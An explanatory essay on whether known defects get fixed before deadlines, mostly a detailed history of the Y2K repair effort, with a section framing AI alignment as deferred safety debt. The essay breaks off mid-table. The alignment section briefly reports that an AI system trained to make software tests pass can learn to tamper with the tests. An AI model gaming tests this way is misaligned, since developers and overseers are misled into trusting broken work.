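# Do known defects get fixed before their deadlines? Y2K, Y2038, IPv4, broken cryptography and AI safety debt

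## Latent defects, deadlines and deferred repairs

Engineers sometimes know years in advance that a system will fail. A counter can hold only so many seconds and a network has only so many addresses, so they can estimate when the counter will overflow or the addresses will run out. Do people fix such defects before the damage starts, and when they do, why?

In 1971 Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned in an article that programs which stored years as two digits would go wrong in 2000. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* lists the article as "What's the Date?". He tried again in 1979 and met "nothing but derision", according to Time's *The History And The Hype*.

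The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, whose developers know of faults in how their systems behave. Some of them propose leaving the harder faults for later systems to fix. Older cases in which the consequences of delay are already known give some idea of how such a plan turns out.

A latent defect is a flaw that exists in a system but does no harm until some later condition holds. For example, a program might work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 it correctly gets 34, but in 2000 the same program gets minus 65.

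*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault "dormant" until an input or outside condition activates it. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it reaches the people or machines that rely on the result. For example, a calculated age of minus 65 is an error, and it becomes a failure if a pension office stops someone's payments because of it.

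Avižienis and colleagues reserve "latent" for errors that nobody has detected, but *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter on large accidents, applies it to errors whose consequences lie dormant until they combine with other factors. The second sense is more useful here because it includes defects that thousands of people may know about but leave unfixed.

Some defects are much easier to study in advance than others. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if its activation is reproducible and "elusive" if it isn't; most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. Date defects are solid because a tester can set the clock on a spare machine to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what breaks when the date changes. Engineers can't use this test on a cipher whose failure depends on somebody working out how to break it.

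A repair removes the defect itself, for example by widening the year to four digits. A workaround avoids or postpones the failure but leaves the defect in place. ITIL (2011), a widely used guide to running computer services, defines a workaround as a way of reducing the impact of a problem "for which a full resolution is not yet available". That definition is narrower than actual practice, since owners often choose a workaround when they know the full repair but don't want to pay for it. Workarounds can also create new deadlines. A program that keeps two-digit years and reads those below 50 as 20xx will go wrong again in 2050. A good workaround also hides how much margin is left. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking a fault can conceal a gradual, eventually fatal, loss of the spare capacity that does the masking.

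### Three kinds of deadline

The deadline is the moment when a latent defect starts to cause failures. Some deadlines are calendar dates, such as the start of the year 2000 or 19 January 2038, when a common 32-bit count of seconds overflows. Such dates are fixed and known in advance. Programs that work with future dates encounter the problem earlier. For example, a thirty-year mortgage signed in 1970 ran to 2000.

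Other deadlines come when a supply runs out. IPv4, the addressing scheme the internet was built on, uses 32-bit addresses, so there are only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. That total is fixed, but the date they run out depends on how fast people take them, and rationing, sharing and resale all delay it. Different users also reach the limit in different years, often by having to pay more for addresses.

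A cipher has no scheduled failure date. It fails when somebody finds a practical attack, which depends on what mathematicians discover and how cheap computing becomes. The finder may be a criminal or an intelligence service with good reason to keep quiet, so the deadline can pass without the owners of the systems that use the cipher noticing. Many faults in AI systems also have no fixed deadline, because the harm depends on how capable the systems become and on what people, some of them hostile, try to do with them.

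Uncertain timing makes waiting easier. In *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, Day and Dennis ask what happens when an organization has a credible warning of trouble but doesn't know when it will come or how bad it will be. Their answer is "Most likely, nothing." But firms also frequently dismiss more specific warnings, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

Ordinary procedure probably accounts for some of the rest. ITIL recommends setting priorities by impact and urgency, where urgency measures how soon a problem will seriously affect the business. Its example is a high-impact incident that may have low urgency because it will have no effect until the end of the financial year. This rule, which is sensible for a help desk, puts a defect due in twenty years near the bottom of the queue every time someone sorts it.

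### Technical debt and the case for waiting

Programmers usually compare deferred work to debt. Technical debt is the extra work that results later from a shortcut taken to ship software sooner. The analogy comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on software for managing short-term securities. Ward Cunningham's team grew the product from a working prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds development, so long as the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. The interest is the time people spend on "not-quite-right code" in the meantime, and Cunningham thought that enough of it could bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill.

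Cunningham thought that taking on some debt suited his own market better than the traditional method, in which a team works out the whole program in detail before writing any of it. He compared that method to paying up front and in full. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, likewise says that the reasons for taking on debt are "not all bad".

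Two-digit years were a debt that made sense at the time. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* cites an estimate that date fields took up as much as 3 percent of all computer data, at least in the early years, so dropping the "19" saved about 1 percent of storage. Memory was very expensive, and the saving recurred for decades. The article calls the truncation rational and says the real historical puzzle is why it persisted.

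Delaying a repair can save money. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair costs $100,000 today and will cost $200,000 in twenty years because there will be more code to change. At a return of 5 percent a year, an owner who sets aside about $75,000 now will have the $200,000 by then, so waiting saves about $25,000. If there is an even chance that the owner scraps the program before then, the expected cost of waiting drops to about $38,000. But if the owner is certain to keep the program and the defect wastes $2,000 of staff time every year, that waste cancels the $25,000 saving. These figures exclude the damage from missing the deadline, which may be much larger than any of them.

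Later repairs may not cost more. The programmer Kent Beck, quoted in Artima's interview with Cunningham, *Working the Program*, described an exponentially rising cost of change as one of the universal assumptions of software engineering and suggested that better technology and practices could produce "quite the opposite". If Beck is right about a given system, its owner has a stronger case for deferring repairs.

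Latent defects fit the loan analogy badly in one respect. Messy code slows programmers down every day, which constantly reminds them of the debt. Two-digit years caused their owners almost no trouble for thirty years. Then every owner had to make all the repairs by the same deadline, while competing to hire the same programmers.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Supervisors who put off preventive maintenance got a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs before machines began to break down more often. By then the cause was months or years in the past, and managers tended to blame their workers instead. When a defect takes twenty years to cause trouble, its owners are even less likely to connect the trouble with the original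 shortcut, and the manager who took the shortcut has most likely changed jobs.

### Alignment as a deferred repair

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because developers don't write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They choose a measure of success, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until it scores well. A system that scores well may still not do what they meant. For instance, a system trained to make software tests pass can learn to tamper with the tests. Developers catch some of these faults and cover others with partial safeguards. A 2026 position paper, *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, extends Cunningham's idea to this situation, defining AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety measures an AI system has and the ones it needs.

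### Five questions and four outcomes

Date fields, internet addresses, ciphers and AI systems have little in common technically. What makes them comparable is a set of questions about the people involved:

1. When did people learn of the defect, and which people?
2. How firm was the deadline?
3. Did anyone know a repair?
4. Who paid for the repair, and who would have suffered without it?
5. What happened at the deadline?

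It matters who knows about a defect, because the person who spots it often has no power over the systems that contain it. According to a Time timeline, Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960. In 1967 the National Bureau of Standards, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept two digits.

A known repair can also be hard or impossible to apply. Avižienis and colleagues give the hardware of a deep-space probe as an example of a system whose faults nobody can practically remove, and many cheap devices on Earth are nearly as hard to reach. Owners have much less reason to pay for a repair when the failure would hurt their customers or neighbors rather than themselves.

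The answers lead to one of four outcomes. A defect counts as repaired in time if the repair reached most of the systems that mattered before the deadline. It counts as worked around if people avoided or postponed the failures without removing the defect. It counts as repaired late if the repair became general only after failures or practical attacks had begun. It is still open if the defect remains and no workaround has dealt with the danger, whether or not the deadline has passed. These classifications cover whole populations of systems and can be rough, since one bank may widen its date fields while another relies on a workaround.

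### Famous cases and quiet deadlines

The best-documented cases are a biased sample of known defects. They became famous because the repair was very expensive, or because the failure caused or threatened serious damage. Defects that were fixed in an afternoon, or ignored without consequence, leave few records. We could therefore infer almost nothing about how often people fix known defects from a tally such as "four out of six repaired in time". The cases are better evidence of how repairs get done and what stalls them, especially where some owners acted promptly and others were late under the same deadline.

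A second limit, which is harder to overcome, is that a successful repair looks the same as a false alarm. Suppose a defect is either serious or harmless, and people either repair it or leave it alone. Disaster follows only if the defect is serious and people leave it alone. So someone who knows only that people repaired the defect and nothing went wrong can't tell whether it was serious, because nothing was likely to go wrong either way.

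The preparedness paradox is that the better people prepare for a danger, the less harm it does, and the less necessary the preparation looks to the public afterwards. In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, gives the year 2000 repairs as the best example, though people still dispute whether those repairs were needed. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) describes a similar case involving the ozone layer. A critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came, without allowing for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible.

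Preventing a disaster earns little credit if nobody notices. Repenning and Sterman took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They found that most organizations rewarded last-minute rescues over the dull work that would have made the rescues unnecessary. Similarly, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the study's estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 of damage.

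*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found in large national surveys that a large majority of respondents preferred prevention to relief and would support more spending on it even at the expense of other things. Supporting prevention in a survey commits respondents to nothing, but the study also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. One explanation the study offers for voters' apparent indifference to prevention is that they seldom hear about it, whereas they hear about relief because it follows a disaster already in the news. If so, the problem is a lack of information, which is easier to fix than indifference.

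The paradox also gives a convenient defense to anyone who exaggerated a threat, because no disaster follows whether the preparation worked or the threat was never serious. A comparison with someone who faced the same danger and did not prepare can help separate the two explanations. Kayyem's NPR interview includes one. The 2011 tsunami that led to the meltdown at Fukushima also struck the nuclear plant at Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake's epicenter and, by her account, hit harder. The staff at Onagawa had prepared for an emergency shutdown, and there was no meltdown. Two plants are a very small sample, and they differed in more than their emergency planning, but the comparison is still evidence that the preparation mattered.

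## How the year 2000 problem was repaired

A program that stores years as two digits works as long as all its dates fall in one century. In 2000, it calculates the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 − 65 = −65. If it stores ages without a sign, the minus disappears and a 35-year-old becomes a plausible 65. Sorting by date also goes wrong, because 00 comes before 99 and so an order from January 2000 comes before everything from 1999. A credit card valid until 00 can look as if it expired in 1900.

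*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes related faults that the same code often contained. Martyn Thomas ran the year 2000 services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Some programmers used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, which would cause trouble in 1999 at the latest. Others wrote "19" into their programs as a constant. Some didn't treat 2000 as a leap year, because they knew that years ending in 00 usually aren't leap years but not that those divisible by 400 are. Programmers who thought that every fourth year was a leap year got 2000 right by luck.

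Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits to save space, since data often sat on punched cards with only 80 columns. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had written such programs and reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved. "It never entered our minds that those programs would have lasted" more than a few years, he said. So the mistake was mostly a bad forecast of how long software would stay in use. New programs also had to work with old data, so the convention continued after punched cards were gone.

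### How the alarm spread

Robert Bemer's warnings in the 1970s changed little. By the late 1980s, expiry dates in 2000 and later were already causing problems for businesses. Thomas repeats, as hearsay, a story that the British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992, a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

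A few large organizations started early. The New York Stock Exchange had finished by the end of 1996, after seven years of work and $30 million, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Computer Systems and the Millennium* (1996), a briefing for British members of parliament. Most organizations were far behind. The briefing also cites a survey of 535 British organizations, which it dates to May 1995. The survey found that 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of the senior managers, who could order and pay for a company-wide repair. Only 8 percent of the organizations had fully audited their systems.

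Senior managers learned of the problem fairly quickly, but the work still lagged. In February 1997 a minister cited a newer survey in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1997). Awareness among senior managers had reached 93 percent, and 65 percent of organizations had audited some of their systems, but only 9 percent had completed an audit and so had a full list of where the defect was. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of organization, so the comparison between them is rough.

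Governments were also late to act. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the federal government as slow at first. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, and President Clinton created a council to direct the national effort in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. Britain set up an awareness body in 1996. After the 1997 election, the new government added another, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million.

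### Three ways to repair a date

Most projects followed the same order. GAO's guide for federal agencies had five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. In practice, a team convinced its management that the problem needed fixing, listed every system and decided which ones mattered, changed the code, tested it and put it back into service.

Making the list was hard. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had kept corrected, undocumented versions of the software in their own directories and had since left. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The Parliamentary Office counted around 2,400 programming languages used since the 1950s, many of which manufacturers no longer supported.

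Testing could then take more than half of total effort, because a change to one part of a program affected eight other functions on average. In the briefing's example, a medium-sized company with 12 million lines of code would need 50 programmers for almost three years, at a cost of about £15 million.

Once a team had found its dates, it had three main options.

*Date expansion* widened every year to four digits. It was the only method that permanently removed the defect from an existing system, but it also took the most work. The team had to change the system's stored data as well as its programs, and every other system that exchanged dates with it had to change at the same time.

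*Windowing* meant keeping two-digit years and having the program guess the century from a chosen cut-off, or pivot. With a pivot of 20, the rule is:

- if the two-digit year is below 20, add 2000;
- otherwise, add 1900.

So 00 becomes 2000, 65 becomes 1965, and the age comes out correctly as 35. The stored data didn't change, which made windowing cheaper and easier to test. But programmers could easily overlook a place in the code that needed the rule, and connected systems had to agree on the pivot. A company's system with a pivot of 20 reads 25 as 1925, while a supplier's system with a pivot of 30 reads it as 2025. A hundred-year window also can't hold dates more than a century apart, so Mary Bandar's "88" would still have come out as 1988. A fixed window also has its own deadline, which is 1 January 2020 for a pivot of 20. Some programmers used a sliding window that moved forward every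 year, which avoids the new deadline but not the hundred-year limit.

*Replacement* meant buying or writing a new system. Suppliers and consultants often recommended it, Thomas says, because they made more money from it. Most companies then added features, the projects overran, and many teams cut testing short as the deadline approached. Thomas was an expert witness in a case about an Australian utility whose new system could not produce accurate bills or collect direct debits. The company ran out of money and the state government had to rescue it. In other places replacement cost almost nothing extra. One large British retailer expected routine replacement to remove all but 500 of the vulnerable PCs in its tills and stock control by 1999.

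Some owners put off the repair instead. At least one US state shortened its driving licenses from four years to three so that they would expire before 2000. Others set their computers' clocks back. A clock set back 28 years, from 2000 to 1972, still gives the right days of the week. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that most fixes outside the United States were temporary rollbacks of this kind that would need proper repair later. The committee also complained that it could learn little about other countries' systems, so "most" may be a guess.

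### Setting the clock forward

Owners could find failures in advance by setting their clocks forward. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler shut down its assembly plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. "We got a lot of surprises," said its chairman, Robert Eaton. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have calculated pay.

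A Swedish nuclear utility reportedly ran the same test in mid-1998, expecting no problems. The reactor's computers didn't recognize 1 January 2000 and shut the reactor down. Thomas cites only a website for this story, so it is weaker evidence than the account of Chrysler's test, which came from the company's own chairman.

Most equipment passed its year 2000 tests. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates. About three of those (4 percent) had problems with the year 2000. Kraft had to check all 832 because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked.

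Systems also had to be tested together. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, part of a study of the US Air Force, quotes an account of a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi. Systems already considered compliant, meaning able to handle dates in 2000 and beyond, still had date problems when the base ran them together.

Some date errors were discovered through accidents rather than tests. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control software at an aluminum plant subtracted the day's number from 366 and got zero. The programmers had allowed only for positive numbers, so the whole system stopped, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, and its operators heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

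### The federal count

The US government left the best record of how the repair progressed. From May 1997, the White House's Office of Management and Budget required the 24 largest departments and agencies to report every quarter on their "mission-critical" systems, the ones they needed to do their main work.

| Date | Mission-critical systems that agencies reported as compliant | Estimated total federal cost |
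| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1997 | 21% | $2.8 billion |
| May 1998 | 40% | $5.0 billion |
| March 1999 | 92% | $7.5 billion (February) |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | $8.4 billion |

In the first year, the share of agencies' systems that were ready rose by 19 percentage points. At that pace, only about 71 percent would have been ready on 1 January 2000. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) therefore warned that a substantial number would miss the deadline unless progress improved dramatically. Progress then sped up, and the share rose from 40 to 92 percent in the next ten months.

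Eleven of the 24 federal agencies still missed the target of finishing all the work by March 1999, according to *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1999), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. The unfinished systems included some for air traffic control and for paying Medicare claims. But the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had earlier changed the target from November to March, so the late agencies had nine months left before the real deadline. In mid-December, OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) counted 6,167 of 6,175 systems as compliant, and the remaining eight were mostly administrative.

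Agencies reported these percentages themselves, and the earlier ones were probably too high. The health department had reported 54 Medicare systems run by outside contractors as compliant at the end of 1998. Willemssen testified that none was ready when an independent contractor checked them.

The cost figures are even less reliable. Agencies' own estimates totaled $2.3 billion in February 1997 and $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). The budget office published somewhat lower totals, partly because it left out spending that it didn't regard as year 2000 work, and the Senate committee settled on $8.5 billion. The health department's estimate alone rose from $91 million to $1.1 billion. Nine of the 24 agencies had not separately tracked their actual spending through 1998, so nobody could check the totals closely. The estimates rose even though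 automated tools were making each line of code cheaper to fix. People still argue about whether the money was well spent.

### Auditors, Visa and Congress

Many owners repaired their systems only when a gatekeeper they depended on forced them to. A gatekeeper is a party, such as an auditor or a card network, that can refuse to deal with unrepaired systems.

Auditors probably put the most effective pressure on companies to repair their systems. An auditor who approves a company's accounts normally has to judge whether the company can stay in business. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients that this judgement would depend on evidence that all critical systems would work in 2000. A board can put off its own IT department for years, but it can't easily do without approved accounts. Companies then demanded assurances from their suppliers, which spread the pressure to firms that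 no auditor had written to. Thomas says that some suppliers took advantage of this by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy new models.

The card network Visa found that about 10 percent of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. It first asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards, which avoided the problem without fixing the machines. A year after its first compliance deadline, 1.3 million outlets worldwide still could not take the cards, and Visa announced monthly charges for banks that had not fixed the problem. Thomas gives the maximum as £10,000 a month, but the newspaper report he quotes gives £100,000. The charges made banks pay for a failure that had mostly inconvenienced shopkeepers and cardholders.

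Regulators set dates as well. In 1996 the US Comptroller of the Currency told the heads of all national banks to finish by the end of 1998, according to Lefkon's *Director's Guide to the Year 2000*. The Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness.

Congress held more than 100 hearings on the problem within four years, and one House subcommittee graded federal agencies on report cards. The Department of Energy told GAO that such visible measures got the attention of its senior management. Companies had been afraid to tell each other which products failed and which fixes worked, in case somebody sued them or accused them of colluding with competitors. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that gave them limited protection. Afterwards several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the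 electricity industry began regional meetings to compare problems and solutions.

International coordination came last. The United Nations first brought national coordinators together in December 1998, and about 120 countries sent delegates. John Koskinen, who chaired the US president's council, later said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". In February 1999 the meeting led to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had UN backing and World Bank money. The center had no power to withhold anything from a country, but it sent bulletins to coordinators in more than 170 countries about every ten days. In its final report, the center credited this sharing with saving late starters from repeating other people's tests (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). A self-assessment is not the best evidence, but the Senate committee also thought the center had probably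 helped slow countries catch up.

This pressure made it harder to set priorities. In the Air Force, fear of legal liability and the press pushed senior officers toward accepting no risk at all. Technical managers who wanted to rank systems by danger had to treat nearly everything alike. One unit summed up its auditors' position as "If it's got power, check it." Another spent months going through its inventory and checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant.

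### Failures after midnight

Organizations around the world reported hundreds of failures after 1 January 2000. The Senate committee found that the organizations had fixed most of them quickly and that none had caused serious disruption. The date fell on a Saturday, and Willemssen (2000) told Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that agencies and companies had used the weekend to find and correct errors before they affected operations.

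The most serious failure the US government reported was at the Pentagon, which temporarily couldn't process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems. It restored full service on 3 January. According to Thomas, a faulty year 2000 fix caused the failure. A system that warns of dangerous wind shear failed at eight American sites for about two hours, during which bad weather could have affected flights. Medicare's contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be a hundred years overdue.

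The true number of failures was certainly higher. The government could not make private companies report problems, and a company that fixed a fault over the weekend had no reason to disclose it. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had described many in those countries.

One failure in England did lasting harm. Nine hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to process screening tests for Down's syndrome, which is more likely the older the mother is. The system had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it got the women's ages wrong. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with Down's syndrome.

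The error in the video bill was obvious, but it took a health visitor to notice the one in PathLAN. The software kept running and its results looked normal, so the hospitals had no reason to call a programmer. Counts of failures over the New Year weekend are therefore a poor guide to errors like this.

As a group, the US government's critical systems count as repaired in time, although some of the repairs used windows, which kept two-digit years and had the program infer the century. Fixed windows only worked around the problem, and nobody knows how many systems used them.

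### When the windows close

The Senate committee warned in its final report that windowed software might fail when it reached its pivot year. Thomas repeated the warning in 2017, using the window that ends in 2019 as his example.

In the first days of January 2020, parking meters in New York began to refuse card payments, and the city had to update 14,000 of them by hand. Mott's *Y2K20?* reported the failure alongside a programmer's claim on Twitter that a "non-trivial number" of systems were now treating the year as 1920, because a common fix had postponed the problem by exactly twenty years. Apart from the date, there is little evidence for this explanation. The meters' operator had failed to update an anti-fraud setting, and the city said that the payment software was configured to end on 1 January 2020, which could be an ordinary expiry date. Ducklin's *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*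 pointed out that card payments had stopped on 2 January, whereas a program that misread 2020 as 1920 should have failed on New Year's Day.

More date windows will run out later. Some PC makers, for example, had their machines read the years 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079, so any still in use will go wrong in 2080. Because programmers chose different pivots, repair staff won't have to deal with all these failures at once, but no single date is likely to prompt auditors' letters and hearings as 2000 did.

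Some of the original bugs also outlasted the repair. In June 2026, *The Y2K Bug In BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000* (Posch, 2026) described one that a hobbyist had just found in an old version of the Unix operating system, running on a computer design from 1975. The fault is in the program that sets the computer's clock from a radio time signal, and appears only with a particular make of receiver. The programmer had written the twentieth century directly into the code, so a search for two-digit year fields could easily have missed it.

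## Whether the year 2000 repairs were needed

So little went wrong in January 2000 that people soon asked whether the repairs had been worth the money. Nobody knows exactly how much they cost. John Koskinen, the US president's year 2000 coordinator, put the cost at $100 billion for the United States and another $100 billion for the rest of the world, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). The market research firm IDC had projected about $300 billion worldwide, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998), and later estimated $320 billion. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also lists a Newsweek journalist's estimate of $500 billion.

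These totals are imprecise because organizations never agreed on what to count. Many budgeted a dollar per line of code. Some of the money was also not extra spending. IDC found that companies mostly paid for repairs by putting off other computer projects, and the US Commerce Department thought some had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway.

### The case for fixing on failure

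The Australian economist John Quiggin publicly doubted the danger in 1999. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most of the money spent specifically on year 2000 compliance was wasted. He thought most organizations should have used "fix on failure", which means repairing a program only after it goes wrong.

Quiggin argues that all software has bugs and that offices have routines for coping with them. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers add independent backups or make the equipment fail safely, like railway crossing gates that drop when the power goes off. Date calculations were notoriously unreliable, so a competent designer would not have let a critical system depend on them. He infers that leap years had been producing wrong dates since the 1960s and that nobody thought the errors worth reporting. The aluminum plant that stopped on the last day of 1996 is a counterexample,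 but he is probably right that such cases were rare.

He makes a similar point about embedded systems, the chips built into lifts, pumps and other equipment. Changing the battery in such a device would reset its date, so a device that needed the right date to work would have failed at its first battery change, long before 2000.

Quiggin also cited an estimate by Gartner, a consultancy, that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, because many organizations began their 2000 financial year then and many programs process future dates. The estimate implied nearly two failures in 2000 for every one in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. Quiggin concluded that the case for fix on failure was decisive by the middle of 1999.

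This inference is weaker than it looks, because seeing no failures doesn't mean that none were likely. If failures occur independently and one was expected in 1999, the chance of seeing none was still 37 percent, and about two more would have been expected in 2000. More importantly, large organizations, including the US government, had repaired many of their critical systems by then. The lack of failures in 1999 was therefore a reason to stop adding new repairs, which is how Quiggin words his conclusion, but it can't show that the earlier ones were unnecessary.

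So the argument rests mainly on countries and organizations that did little. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. *Countdown to Year 2000 What You See Is What You Get* (Reid, 1999) cited a survey in which more than 40 percent of 14 million small businesses planned no action. Quiggin found that all these countries and firms, and unprepared schools, had few problems or none.

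The US president's council answered that small firms don't report problems they fix quickly. It cited surveys from before the new year in which over 70 percent of companies had already experienced date faults, almost all of which the public never heard about. Quiggin replied that these companies had successfully fixed the faults after they occurred.

He made an exception for a few "mission-critical" systems that have to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. The choice for any one system can be written as a comparison. Repairing it in advance is cheaper if

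A < p × (F + D)

where A is the cost of finding and fixing the defect beforehand, p is the probability that the system would otherwise fail, F is the cost of fixing it afterwards and D is the damage in the meantime. The product p × D is the owner's exposure, the probability of harm times its size. Kraft found about three faulty controllers among 832, so p was about 0.4 percent. If checking each one cost $500, to take an invented figure, the checks would pay only if a failure cost more than about $139,000. A batch of undercooked food could easily cost that much. A fax machine that prints the wrong year could not.

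Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. With the PathLAN screening tests, the damage was irreversible by the time anyone noticed. D can be large even for a system that doesn't run continuously.

### Who gets the blame

If so much of the spending was unnecessary, somebody should have objected. Quiggin explains the lack of objections by what a manager stood to gain or lose. A manager who argued for fix on failure could expect modest credit for saving money, and would get the blame if anything broke. One who repaired everything was almost safe, because a quiet new year would look like a success. Quiggin thinks consultants mostly exploited a worry that already existed, rather than persuading the world to spend the money.

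The risk of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Jurors could easily understand the defect, and everyone knew that a complete repair was possible, so a company that skipped it and then had failures would have had little defense. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily over such losses. The shared language also helped spread the alarm, as American warnings appeared in Australian newspapers within days.

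There is some direct evidence that managers thought this way. A columnist in Business News' *Y2K funds seem to be well spent* doubted anyone would ever know whether Australia's A$12 billion had been necessary, but would not have wanted to be the one who didn't spend it. An IT manager quoted anonymously in Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* told senior colleagues they had overspent, and got a reprimand. Stuart Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who expected only small effects but kept this to himself because he needed his superiors' commitment to make changes.

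Managers also had reasons to do too little. Umpleby describes how a middle manager with ten systems to repair might sign a contract for six of them and report those six as "done" before anyone had started work. For most of the previous thirty years, nobody had got into trouble for ignoring the defect. The fear of blame that Quiggin describes took hold only after the problem became famous. That fear makes overspending likely from about 1998 on, but it can't show how much managers overspent, because they would have felt the same fear if the danger had been as great as the warnings said.

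### What late starters gained

Thomas, the former Deloitte consultant, calls the skeptics' lesson "completely the wrong conclusion". He says the new year was quiet because people had already found and corrected a huge number of errors. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for instance, discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. Fix on failure would have been a poor policy there, since the army might have discovered the fault only during an air attack. BP Exploration told Thomas's consultants that one error they had found on its oil platforms justified its entire program. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from a satisfied customer and was reported by the supplier.

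Errors found in Britain don't explain why Italy had so little trouble. Thomas argues that countries that started late benefited from work others had already done. When a supplier corrected a product, customers everywhere could get the correction. The New Zealand columnist Rankin made the same point in *Rankin On Thursday* in January 2000, writing that American companies designed most of the world's hardware and software, so many American fixes applied worldwide. A later article in The Conversation argues that these patches protected even people who had made no preparations.

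Repairs also became much cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that in 1996 estimates for business software on large computers ran from $1 to $2 per line of code. The cost then fell to a few cents as automated tools for finding and fixing dates improved, although forecasters had expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998. A program of 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 to repair at the 1996 rates, but about $9,000 at three cents a line. Late starters also knew where to look. Early on, nobody knew which power plants or telephone exchanges contained dangerous chips, and years of testing showed that few did.

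Some help was more direct. Motorola's $225 million budget paid for helping its Asian suppliers find faults and for overtime on paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year, according to the press article *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*.

Quiggin had two objections to this explanation. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one, other countries' work could not have removed it. And if waiting worked for Italy, Australia could have waited too.

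The first objection is partly right. A supplier can correct a standard accounting package once for all its customers, but it can't correct a program that a bank wrote for itself. So Thomas's explanation works only if the large Italian organizations also repaired their own software. The savings in the second objection depended on early starters, who paid to develop the tools that later became cheap. If every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy. Nobody in 1996 could count on the savings, since forecasters predicted that delay would make repairs more expensive. But one country could still have saved money by letting others go first, especially if it depended little on computers.

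### Spending per telephone line

The Cooperation Center tried to compare countries' spending using IDC's figures for 1999. Since nobody had good counts of computers, it divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines.

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines (1997) | Spending per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
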